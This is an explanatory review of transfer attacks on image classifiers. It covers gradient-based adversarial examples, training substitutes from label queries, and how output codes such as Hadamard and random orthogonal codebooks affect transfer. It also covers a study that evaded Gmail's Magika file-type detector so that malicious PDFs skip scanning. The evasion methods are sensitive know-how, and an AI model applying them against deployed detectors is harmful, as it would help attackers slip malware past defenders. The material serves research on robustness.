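# Transfer attacks from a substitute model, and how output encodings affect them

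## Classifiers, adversarial examples and output codes

A transfer attack is a way to fool a machine-learning classifier without access to it. The attacker alters an input until their own model (the substitute model) misclassifies it, then submits the altered input to the classifier they want to fool (the target model). This works surprisingly often. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that models with different architectures and training data often misclassify the same altered input. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the alteration can be too small for a person to notice.

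Researchers disagree about why transfer attacks work. *Multi-way Encoding for Robustness* (Kim, Bargal and colleagues, 2019) proposes that they work because nearly all classifiers represent each class in the same way, as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. On this view, a model that encoded its classes differently would be harder to attack from a substitute.

### From pixels to a class

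An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values, here numbers between 0 and 1, and returns one of k classes. In a neural network, many layers turn the pixels into features, which are numbers that respond to patterns in the picture. A last layer then computes one weighted sum of the features for each class. These sums are the logits, which *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) likewise defines as the numerical output of the final linear layer. Logits can be any real number, and the network returns the class with the largest one.

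Training needs scores that behave like probabilities. The softmax function supplies them. If zᵢ is the logit of class i, then

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)).

With four classes and logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, softmax gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The label for a training image is a vector t of the same length, with a 1 in the place of the true class and 0 elsewhere. This is the one-hot encoding. The usual loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is, is the cross-entropy:

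L = −(t₁ ln p₁ + … + tₖ ln pₖ).

All the tᵢ but one are zero, so the sum reduces to −ln p for the true class. The loss is therefore also called negative log-likelihood, as in the lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025). In the example, the loss is −ln 0.64, or 0.44, if the first class is the true one, and 3.44 if the last class is.

To reduce the loss, one needs its derivative with respect to each logit, and this turns out to be very simple:

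∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − tᵢ.

*Random Feature Representation Boosting* (2025) derives the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. In the example, with the first class true, the four derivatives are −0.36, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. A training step moves the logits the opposite way, so it raises the true class's logit and lowers all the others. The signs depend only on which class is true, and Kim and colleagues base their argument about shared weaknesses on this.

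Backpropagation uses the chain rule to carry these derivatives backwards through the layers, and a developer uses them to adjust the weights. The calculation can also continue past the first layer to the pixels, where it gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. These rates form the input gradient, ∇ₓL. An attacker moves the image along this gradient to make the network fail.

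### Adversarial examples and how to make them

An adversarial example is an input x′ that a model misclassifies although it is very close to an input x that the model classifies correctly. "Very close" usually means that no pixel changes by more than ε, written ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. Every pixel must also stay between 0 and 1. Typical limits are 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. MNIST digits remain readable even under the much larger limit because they are almost pure black and white. This kind of limit is not a very good stand-in for human perception. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) adopted it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and named better measures of similarity as a task for future research.

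The quickest attack is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where y is the true class. Every pixel moves by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, however small that gradient is. The formula comes from treating the loss as a straight-line function of the pixels near x and asking which move within the limit raises it most.

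A toy case shows the mechanics. Take a picture with four pixels, (0.50, 0.20, 0.80, 0.40), and a linear classifier for two classes whose first logit exceeds its second by

s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄.

Here s is 0.4, so the classifier correctly picks the first class, with probability 0.60. The input gradient of the cross-entropy is −0.40 times the weights, or (−0.80, 1.20, −0.40, 0.80). With ε = 0.1, the attack lowers the first and third pixels and raises the other two, which gives (0.40, 0.30, 0.70, 0.50). Now s is −0.4, and the classifier picks the wrong class with probability 0.60.

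No pixel moved by more than 0.1, yet s moved by 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1 + 2) = 0.8, because all four changes push it in the same direction. If a linear model has n inputs and the average size of its weights is m, the attack shifts the output by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs while ε stays fixed, and even a small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 inputs. Random noise of the same size shifts the output far less, since its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued from this that adversarial examples arise because ordinary networks are too close to linear, and their results fit the argument. Accuracy under attack is the share of attacked images that a model still classifies correctly. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one gradient step left a shallow softmax classifier with 0.1% accuracy under attack and a deeper network with 10.6%.

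For a linear model the single step is exact. For a deep network the gradient changes along the way, and the direction that looked best at x may be a poor one further out. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π clips any pixel outside the limit back to its edge. In the toy case with α = 0.06, the first pixel would go from 0.50 to 0.44 and then to 0.38, and clipping would return it to 0.40. The method is called descent, although the loss goes up, because it descends on the negative loss. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer computes the loss for that class and takes steps that reduce it instead. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this variant.

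To test the strength of projected gradient descent, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points inside the limit around each of several test images. The runs ended far apart but at nearly the same loss, without outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients will do much better, so a network that withstands projected gradient descent should withstand the others too. They did not rule out rare, higher peaks in the loss that gradient methods miss.

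In adversarial training, the developer runs such an attack on the training images and trains the network on the altered images, with or without the clean ones. Mądry and colleagues describe this as choosing the weights that minimise the worst loss an attacker can cause within the limit. The CIFAR-10 network they trained this way was 46% accurate under their strongest attacks.

Both attack formulas require the input gradient, which can't be computed without the model's weights. An attacker who has the target's weights can apply the formulas to it directly (a white-box attack). In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks those weights but can apply the formulas to a substitute model and hope that the resulting adversarial examples also fool the target.

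### Three ways to label four classes

An output encoding consists of a codebook, which assigns each class a target vector (its codeword); a loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the right codeword; and a decoding rule, which turns an output back into a class. Classifiers usually combine one-hot codewords, cross-entropy and a rule that picks the class with the largest logit, but each part can be changed separately. Kim and colleagues, for instance, trained one network on one-hot codewords with squared error in place of cross-entropy, and another that kept softmax and cross-entropy but used a different codebook.

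Here are three codebooks for classes A to D.

| Class | One-hot | Hadamard | Random orthogonal (length 6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 0.15, −0.62, 0.41, 0.26, −0.21, 0.57 |
| B | 0, 1, 0, 0 | +1, −1, +1, −1 | −0.48, 0.13, 0.72, −0.32, 0.37, 0.03 |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0.51, 0.28, −0.07, −0.60, 0.12, 0.53 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 1 | +1, −1, −1, +1 | 0.27, −0.47, −0.14, 0.01, 0.80, −0.20 |

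The Hadamard codebook is built by a doubling rule called Sylvester's construction, which starts with the single entry +1. Each doubling arranges four copies of the current table in a square and flips every sign in the lower right copy. Two doublings give the table above. Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, use codes of this kind, with a length that is a power of two and at least the number of classes, so ten classes need length 16.

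For strings of bits, the natural measure of separation is the Hamming distance, the number of places in which two codewords differ. If the closest two codewords differ in d places, a decoder can repair any ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ wrong bits, because the damaged string is still nearer to the right codeword than to any other. Two one-hot codewords always differ in exactly two places, however many classes there are, so a one-hot code repairs nothing. Hadamard codewords of length L differ in L/2 places. At length 16 that is eight, enough to repair three wrong bits. At length 4 it is only two, so the Hadamard column in the table is no better than the one-hot column in this respect. It is even slightly wasteful: the first entry is the same for every class, and Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, delete it. For four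 classes one needs a longer code to gain anything, for example these seven-bit codewords:

- A: 1111111
- B: 0000111
- C: 0011001
- D: 0101010

Any two of them differ in four places, so the decoder can repair one error.

The random orthogonal code has real-valued entries, so counting differing bits makes no sense, and ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance takes over. Kim and colleagues build the code by Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation. Draw k random vectors a₁, …, aₖ, each of length l, where l is at least k. Scale the first to length 1 and call it e₁. From the second, subtract the part that points along e₁, and scale what remains to length 1:

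u₂ = a₂ − (a₂ · e₁)e₁, e₂ = u₂ / ‖u₂‖.

The procedure subtracts from each later vector the parts along all the earlier e's, then rescales it. The resulting vectors are mutually perpendicular, and multiplying each by a constant β gives the codewords. The table's example has β = 1 and began with a₁ = (0.3, −1.2, 0.8, 0.5, −0.4, 1.1) and a₂ = (−0.9, 0.2, 1.4, −0.6, 0.7, 0.1). These two were already almost perpendicular (a₂ · e₁ is 0.07), so the subtraction barely changed a₂. On MNIST, Kim and colleagues used codewords of length 2,000 with β = 1,000. They dropped softmax and cross-entropy, trained with the mean squared error between output and codeword, and decoded by choosing the nearest codeword.

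Perpendicular vectors of length 1 are √2 (about 1.41) apart in any number of dimensions. One-hot codewords are such vectors, so a random orthogonal code with β = 1 is a one-hot code rotated at random into a larger space, and it puts the classes no further apart. The Hadamard codewords above are also perpendicular, with length 2 and distance 2.83, so their ratio of distance to length is the same. The random orthogonal code does change the orientation of the codewords relative to the individual output neurons, the number of those neurons, the scale and the loss.

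Nearest-codeword decoding works the same way for all three. Suppose a network with the Hadamard codebook returns (0.9, 0.3, 0.7, −0.9). The squared distances from this output to the codewords of A, B, C and D are 4.2, 1.8, 3.4 and 8.2, so the answer is B. The second number has the wrong sign for B, but it is small and the other three fit well. Rounding each number to its sign before decoding would lose this information and produce a three-way tie, because (+1, +1, +1, −1) differs in one place from each of the codewords of A, B and C.

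Another drawback of rounding, for anyone who studies attacks, is that a count of differing bits has no useful gradient. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, replace the count with a score that has one. They squash each output into the range from −1 to 1, multiply it by the matching codeword entry and add up the products. Without the squashing, the four numbers above give scores of 1.0, 2.2, 1.4 and −1.0, so the prediction is again B. For codewords of equal length, the largest score always belongs to the nearest codeword. Görnhardt and colleagues want class probabilities, so they divide these scores by the code length and find the closest set of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. In the example, this gives 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.

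### Coded outputs as a way to gain accuracy

Machine learning researchers first used coded outputs to reduce errors on ordinary data. Dietterich and Bakiri (1995), in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, treated classification as communication over a noisy channel. The message is the true class, and the noise comes from small training samples, poor features and flaws in the learning algorithm. If each class has a long codeword and each bit is learned separately, the classifier can still give the right answer when a few bits are wrong. Their 15-bit code for the ten handwritten digits has codewords that differ in at least seven places, so the decoder can correct up to three wrong bits.

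They tested the idea on eight datasets, using decision trees (classifiers made of chained yes-or-no questions) and the small neural networks of the time. The coded trees significantly beat trees that predict the class directly on six datasets and tied on the other two. On NETtalk, where the task is to pronounce English words letter by letter, the coded trees got 74.3% of letters right, compared with 70.0% for direct prediction and 68.6% for one tree per class, the equivalent of one-hot. Neural networks gained less on the same task, scoring 74.9% with the codes and 72.9% with one-hot. On letter recognition with the full 16,000 training examples, one-hot was very slightly ahead.

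Error correction depends more on the bits going wrong roughly independently than on the length of the code. Dietterich and Bakiri point out that it works only under this condition, because a decoder that can fix three errors fails when eight occur together. They therefore call for codebooks whose columns differ as well as their rows, so that no two bits represent nearly the same division of the classes. *Reducing Multiclass to Binary* (Allwein, Schapire and Singer, 2000) later placed one-against-all, all-pairs and error-correcting schemes in a single framework, with a general method for combining the binary outputs.

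Kumoi and colleagues analyze how the distance between codewords affects a coded classifier's extra error, meaning its error beyond that of the best possible classifier. They model each bit's classifier as correct apart from random noise. If the noise is independent from bit to bit, the extra error shrinks exponentially as the minimum distance grows, provided that this distance grows faster than the logarithm of the number of classes. If the distance between the codewords of the two most likely classes stays bounded, some extra error always remains. If the noise affects whole classes, so that many bits share it, they prove that no codebook of any length can remove the extra error.

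The experiments on image features from a standard network (ResNet-50) follow the same pattern. With 256 ImageNet classes, the shortest possible code, eight bits with a minimum distance of 1, gave an error rate of 87%. A code with a minimum distance of 508 reduced this to 13%, slightly better than the 16% of an ordinary softmax classifier on the same features. However, it required 32,640 binary classifiers. In smaller tests with 12 CIFAR-100 classes, the benefit had largely levelled off by a distance of about 36.

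The errors in all of this work come from limited data and chance, not from inputs chosen to cause them. Philippon and Gagné date the use of error-correcting output codes against deliberate attacks to 2019, more than two decades after Dietterich and Bakiri's paper.

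## How an attack from a substitute model works

### What the attacker knows

In the strictest form of a transfer attack, the attacker sends nothing to the target until the altered images are ready. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) assumes this kind of attacker, with full access to one or more substitutes. Other attackers may also have the target's training data, know its architecture, or be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. These are called label queries if the target returns only a class name, and score queries if it also returns a number for each class, such as a probability.

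*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on model stealing, in which an attacker trains a copy of an image classifier from its answers. It sorts attackers by the data they have, the answers they receive, and the architecture of their substitute. The attacker may have images from the same source as the target's training set, images of the same kind from elsewhere, unrelated images, or no real images. The target may return labels, scores, or explanations based on gradients, and the substitute may or may not share the target's architecture. The review found no papers for a quarter of these 24 combinations.

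This scheme leaves out the output encoding, which is a separate piece of knowledge. Two networks can share their training data and every layer except the last, yet use different codewords. An attacker may know the exact codebook, only the kind of code and its length, or nothing about the encoding. An attacker who knows nothing about it will probably train a one-hot substitute, because one-hot encoding is the default.

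Papers use "black-box" for very different attackers, so a defence that holds against "black-box attacks" in one paper may not have been tested against the kind of attacker described in another. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) uses the term for an attacker who has no large training set and can only submit inputs and read labels. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) gives the black-box attacker the target's architecture, its training code and data much like the target's, withholding only the weights and a few secrets. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) uses the term only for attackers who query the target, and puts transfer attacks in a separate category. *RobustBlack* (Djilani,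 Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compares 13 black-box attacks, of which nine are transfer attacks and four use queries.

### Where the substitute comes from

The easiest substitute to obtain is a public model. Developers have released many trained networks for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and Fenaux and colleagues took 81 undefended models from the PyTorch software library. An attacker who uses a public model needs no data and no training, but has to accept the developer's choice of architecture and output encoding. The encoding is nearly always one-hot.

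Training a substitute on the target's own data, or similar data, takes more work but lets the attacker control the substitute's design. They can copy the target's architecture, train several networks from different random starting weights, or pick an unusual codebook. The obstacle is getting the data. Nasr and colleagues gathered 20 million files to train their substitute.

Papernot and colleagues showed in 2016 that an attacker can train a substitute model without the target's training set, using a handful of images and the target's answers.

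1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, for instance ten images of each digit.
2. Ask the target to label them.
3. Train a substitute on the labelled images.
4. For each image x, compute on the substitute how the score of the label that the target gave changes with each pixel. Move every pixel by a small step λ in the direction of the sign, and add the new image to the set.
5. Return to step 2 with the enlarged set.

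Step 4 doubles the set each time, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. It is meant to concentrate the queries where the classifier's output varies. When Papernot and colleagues instead queried the target on randomly chosen noisy inputs, the substitutes failed to learn.

Papernot and colleagues tried this on MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers for its customers and kept the weights private. The target recognised MNIST digits with 94.97% accuracy. A substitute that started from 150 test images reached 81.20%, and one that started from 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad reached 67.00%. With the fast gradient sign method and ε = 0.3, the target misclassified 84.24% of the images made on the better substitute and 78.72% of those made on the worse one. The worse substitute was nearly as useful to the attacker even though it got a third of ordinary digits wrong. Architecture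 seems to matter more. In a separate test with nine substitutes and ε = 0.4, the misclassification rate ranged from 43% to 76%, and the best substitute was the one that copied the target's architecture. Papernot and colleagues call this impact limited, which understates a gap of more than 30 points.

The attacker sees only class names. Suppose the target uses the four-class Hadamard codebook from the previous section. For some image, its last layer produces (0.9, 0.3, 0.7, −0.9), and it finds the nearest codeword and returns "B". The attacker records "B" and trains the substitute with any vector they choose for that class, usually (0, 1, 0, 0). A target with one-hot encoding or random orthogonal codewords of length 2,000 would also have returned "B" if it had classified the image as B. The target need not be a neural network. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes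 that only the substitute must have gradients, and lists decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers among the models that researchers have attacked this way.

A secret codebook can't stop an attacker from training a substitute on the target's answers to queries, although the substitute's gradients may still differ from the target's. The attacker would learn more from score queries if the target returned its raw output vector, because the vector's length alone would reveal an unusual code. A service can avoid this by converting the vector to class probabilities before answering.

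An attacker who knows the class names can train a fairly accurate substitute before querying the target. In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make photos of each class and trained a substitute on them. On CIFAR-10, the substitute was 80.6% accurate before they sent the target any queries. Using 200,000 label queries raised this to 87.86%, against about 93% for the target. In their attack test, with a budget of 150,000 queries, projected gradient descent on the substitute fooled the target 67% of the time.

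### Making examples that carry over

Any white-box attack will run on the substitute, but the one that fools the substitute most reliably may do poorly on the target. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, allowing each pixel to change by at most 16/255 of its range. Ten small gradient steps on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time. They fooled Swin, a vision transformer (a network that splits the picture into patches and relates them to one another), only 15.7% of the time. A single large step fooled ResNet-50 only 49.2% of the time but fooled Swin slightly more often, at 19.4%. Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting. With many steps, the attack adapts the picture to details of the substitute that other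 networks do not share.

Momentum is the simplest remedy. The attack keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along the sign of the total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁,

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)).

Here μ sets how much of the old direction is kept, and dividing by ‖∇ₓL‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, gives every step the same weight. If a pixel's gradient has been positive for four steps and turns negative once, the pixel keeps moving up. Directions that persist over several steps accumulate, while those that flip at every step, which are more likely to be specific to the substitute model, cancel out.

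Input variation applies the same idea to the picture. Before computing each gradient, the attack randomly resizes the picture and pads it back to full size. This steers the attack away from changes that work only when the pixels line up exactly with the substitute's filters and toward changes that work in all the resized copies, which are more likely to work on a network with different filters.

An attacker with several substitutes can look for a change that works on all of them by averaging their probabilities, logits or losses. Averaging the losses has the advantage of working even when the substitutes' output vectors differ in length, although the attacker may have to rescale losses of very different size.

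The gains are large. This table gives the percentage of altered pictures that three vision transformers misclassified in Wang and colleagues' tests, which used only convolutional networks as substitutes.

| Attack | ViT | PiT | Swin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step, ResNet-50 | 11.9 | 14.1 | 19.4 |
| Ten steps, ResNet-50 | 7.5 | 11.7 | 15.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum, ResNet-50 | 14.5 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
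| Momentum and random resizing, ResNet-50 | 27.5 | 39.7 | 45.3 |
| Momentum, four substitutes | 32.2 | 52.6 | 65.3 |

The overall averages that Wang and colleagues report are less informative because they include the substitutes themselves, which are four of the thirteen models for the attack with four substitutes. The best attack in the benchmark that used only ResNet-50 combines many random transformations and reached 90.6%, 95.3% and 96.3% on the same three targets. Several later variants of momentum did worse than an older one, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons in the original papers.

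High rates like these also depend on a generous pixel limit and an undefended target. Djilani and colleagues found that, with a limit of 4/255, most of their 13 attacks still fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 more than 40% of the time, but none reached 17% against an adversarially trained one. The success rate of one of the strongest transfer attacks fell from about 90% to about 3%. The substitutes in this test had ordinary training, and attackers do somewhat better against a defended target if their substitute is also defended.

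### Counting successes

An untargeted attack succeeds if the target gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the target gives the wrong answer the attacker chose in advance, which is usually much harder. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, an attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the picture fooled Swin 84.7% of the time when untargeted but 29.2% when targeted, even though the targeted version took 300 steps instead of ten. The difference isn't always so large. An attack that learns which transformations to combine scored 86.4% untargeted and 84.3% targeted.

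Papers also use different denominators to calculate their percentages. Suppose two attacks each alter 1,000 images that both models originally classified correctly.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images that fool both models | 300 | 450 |
| Images that fool only the substitute | 200 | 450 |
| Images that fool only the target | 20 | 10 |
| Images that fool neither | 480 | 90 |
| Transfer rate over all images | 32% | 46% |
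| Transfer rate over images that fooled the substitute | 60% | 50% |

Attack B is better by one measure and worse by the other. The target's owner needs only the rate over all images, which directly gives the accuracy under attack (68% and 54%). Someone who wants to know whether two models share weaknesses also needs the rate over successes, because an attack that rarely fools its own substitute will show little transfer over all images, whatever the two models have in common. This can easily happen when the substitute has an unusual output code and the attack is poorly suited to the substitute's loss. The rate over successes is also biased, because a weak attack tends to succeed only on images that were already close to the decision boundary, and any model may be easy to fool on these.

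Papernot and colleagues report a "success rate" on the substitute and a "transferability", which is the share of all altered images that the target gets wrong. Wang and colleagues also count over all altered images, while Oliynyk and colleagues count only over those that fooled the substitute. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) also require both models to give the same wrong label. Under this requirement, attack A's 60% would fall to 36% if the two models agreed on the wrong label for 180 of the 300 images in the first column.

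A count of wrong answers on altered images also includes images that the classifier would have got wrong unaltered. The MetaMind classifier, for example, got about 5% of ordinary digits wrong. Djilani and colleagues avoid this problem by counting changed predictions, but their method counts a change from wrong to right as a success. The size of the alteration matters even more. Oliynyk and colleagues found pixel limits from 0.01 to 0.90 in twelve papers that report transferability, so they advise against using the published scores to compare attacks.

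### A production malware detector

The study by Nasr and colleagues shows how these choices affect an attack on a system in daily use. Gmail scans attachments with specialised detectors for different file types, such as PDFs and Windows programs. A small neural network called Magika identifies each file's type and helps route it to the right detector. An attacker who makes Magika mistake a malicious PDF for another type of file can keep it from reaching the detector that would have caught it.

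Nasr and colleagues measured an alteration by the number of bytes changed, because files have no pixels to adjust slightly. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, the middle and the end. The attack uses gradients to pick promising bytes, tries replacements, keeps the one that helps the attack most, and repeats. They tested it on 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika supported.

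At first the researchers didn't need a substitute, because Google had published Magika and Gmail ran the same weights. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases and kept the files valid. The researchers also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, but they had to remove the .pdf extension because Gmail appears to send files with that extension straight to the PDF scanner.

The next tests measured how much keeping the production weights private would help. The attacker trains substitutes on similar data with the published code. When the target differed from the substitute only in its random initialisation and the order of its training data, a ten-byte change developed on one substitute succeeded against the target 35% of the time, compared with 90% in the white-box attack. Training more substitutes and attacking them together closed most of this gap.

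Hiding which parts of the file the network reads helped more, but an attacker with up to 4,096 substitutes, each reading slightly different parts, still had a success rate above 90%. The attack took less work when the attacker first sent probe files to this experimental target to narrow down the hidden positions. Adversarial training worked against small changes but lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training attacks changed ten bytes, and to below 90% when they changed fifteen.

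The defence that Google deployed passes the bytes through a single round of AES, a standard encryption method, with a secret key before the network reads them. Full encryption would leave the network nothing to learn from, but the network can still recognise file types after one round. Nasr and colleagues tested this defence against an attacker with 512 substitutes, each trained with a different key, and report that a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds only 20% of the time. The secret is in the input encoding, and the output labels are unchanged. An attacker who obtains the weights and the key can still break the system, and Nasr and colleagues do not rule out that examples made on unrelated models would transfer.

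### An attack with a guarantee

Unlike the attacks described so far, Chistyakova and Pautov's method comes with a guarantee of success for an attacker who can make label queries. It uses distillation, which means training a small network to reproduce another network's answers, and works on one image x at a time.

1. Query the target on x and on 299 similar images, and train a substitute on the answers.
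2. Run a momentum attack on the substitute, within the pixel limit ε around x, to get a candidate z₁.
3. Submit the candidate to the target. Stop if the target gives the same wrong label as the substitute.
4. Otherwise add the candidate and the target's answer to the training set, and train the substitute again.
5. Search for the next candidate closer to the last one. The distance between successive candidates must shrink by a factor t, for instance 0.99, in each round. Return to step 3.

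The proof uses this shrinking distance between successive candidates, which by round j is at most tʲ⁻¹ε in any pixel. Assume that moving every pixel by at most d changes none of the substitute's class scores by more than γd. Assume also that the substitute fits its training points, with the top score leading the next by more than 2κ. Once tʲ⁻¹ε is below κ/γ, every score changes by less than κ between the last two candidates, so the substitute must give both the same label. This label is wrong because the new candidate fools the substitute. The previous candidate is in the training set, where the substitute's labels match the target's, so the target has already misclassified it.

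The argument uses only the target's labels, so it holds for any output encoding. It also assumes nothing about the target's robustness, even though a target that is right everywhere within the limit has no adversarial examples. It does assume that the attack on the substitute succeeds in every round. This assumption would fail against a perfectly robust target, because the retrained substitute would eventually give the right label throughout the shrinking search region. Chistyakova and Pautov say that one can check the assumption in practice, and name reducing the dependence on it as future work.

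The guarantee can also take many rounds to apply. With ε = 0.125 and t = 0.99, as in the experiments, and invented values of κ = 0.1 and γ = 10, it takes about 250. The budget for ImageNet was 500 queries, and step 1 uses 300 of them, leaving 200. With values like these, any success within the budget would have come before the guarantee applied.

The distillation attack succeeded on all 100 ImageNet pictures tested against a ResNet-50, with an average of 488 queries per picture. The largest pixel change in each picture averaged 0.153, or 39/255. That is more than twice the limit in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, and above the 0.125 that Chistyakova and Pautov give as their starting limit. GeoDA, a label-query attack that uses no substitute, also succeeded on every picture, with an average of 525 queries and a change of 0.180. On CIFAR-10, the distillation attack needed 291 queries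 and a change of 0.061.

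## Why an example made on one model fools another

An attacker using a substitute model alters an image in a direction that raises the substitute's loss. Whether the altered image also fools the target depends on how the target's loss changes in that direction.

### The first-order condition

For a small change δ to an input x, the target's loss L is roughly a straight-line function of the pixels:

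L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · g.

The target's loss increases by about δ · g, where g is the target's input gradient at x and the dot is the inner product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results). The substitute's gradient ĝ affects this increase only through the attacker's choice of δ.

Suppose the attacker may choose any δ of Euclidean length at most ε. The best choice on the substitute points straight along its gradient, so δ = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖, and the rise in the target's loss becomes

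δ · g = ε ‖g‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive this formula. With the target's weights, the attacker could have achieved ε ‖g‖, so cos θ is the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer.

Suppose a picture has three pixels, the substitute's gradient is (2, −1, 2), and ε = 0.3. The gradient has length 3, so δ = (0.2, −0.1, 0.2). An attacker sends the altered picture to two targets, both of which distinguish two classes and have a loss of 0.2 on the original picture.

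| | Aligned target | Unaligned target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient g | (1, −2, 2) | (2, 2, −1) |
| cos θ | 0.89 | 0 |
| Rise in loss | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 |
| Rise in a white-box attack | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the true class, before and after | 0.82, 0.37 | 0.82, 0.82 |

The attack fools the first target and has no effect on the second, although a white-box attack would work equally well on both.

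If the limit applies to each pixel separately, as in most of the experiments so far, the target's loss rises by ε times the sum of sign(ĝᵢ)gᵢ. Only the signs of the substitute's gradient matter, and each is weighted by the target's gradient at that pixel. With ε = 0.2, the change is (0.2, −0.2, 0.2). It raises the aligned target's loss by 1.0, as much as a white-box attack would, because all three signs match those of the target's gradient. The same change lowers the unaligned target's loss by 0.2.

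### Aligned gradients and smooth substitutes

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers that tell handwritten eights from nines. They trained targets and substitutes on separate sets of 5,900 images, using several kinds of linear and nonlinear classifier, including small neural networks. Each kind came in a strongly and a weakly regularised version. Regularisation penalises complicated solutions, which makes the model's output vary more smoothly. The higher the average cosine between two models, the closer the transfer attack came to the white-box attack. The factor ‖g‖ also mattered. Within each kind of classifier, the smoother version had smaller gradients and was harder to fool. This comparison does not work between different kinds, because the weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable.

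A third influence, which the formula leaves out, is how much the substitute's loss depends on the particular images in its training set. If those images create many bumps in the loss, the attack may climb a bump that the target lacks. Demontis and colleagues estimated this dependence by retraining each substitute on ten different samples and measuring how much its loss varied. Substitutes with more variable losses produced worse transfer attacks, and smooth ones did better on average even with a fifth of the training data. The attacker has to alter the image more to fool a smooth substitute, but the alteration is more likely to carry over to the target.

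The formula does not apply to random forests, another target in the same experiments, because they combine many decision trees and have no input gradient. Attacks from most of the other models still fooled them with small changes. For example, one tree separated eights from nines by checking whether a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

The evidence so far is correlational, but Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018) manipulated the gradients in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*. They trained eight pairs of small convolutional networks to have parallel gradients and eight pairs to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. This is good evidence that gradient alignment causes transfer, at least in small networks.

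Adam and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 or more between cosine and transfer. They compared six variants of a single network, with noise-removing modules switched on or off at three places. The three variants with a module at the input had cosines of 0.65 to 0.77 with the attacked network, and the strongest attack transferred to them 78% to 96% of the time. The three without an input module had cosines of 0.19 to 0.25 and transfer rates below 1%. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because two clusters this far apart would produce a high correlation even if cosine and transfer were unrelated within each cluster.

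### Large networks with nearly perpendicular gradients

Larger networks fit the formula less well. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five ImageNet networks on 100 pictures that all five classified correctly. The average cosine between the gradients of two networks was only 0.01 to 0.04, so by the formula a transfer attack should have 1% to 4% of the white-box effect. But an attack that ran for 100 steps on one network fooled the others on 61% to 95% of the pictures, and a single step along the gradient did about as well.

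The size of the changes explains part of this. The typical pixel change (root mean square) was large, about 23 on a scale of 0 to 255. When Liu and colleagues kept it between 1.2 and 1.6, the attack still fooled its own substitute every time but fooled the other networks on at most 16% of the pictures. Size alone is not enough, though, because random noise of about the same size as the original changes left the five networks 67% to 86% accurate.

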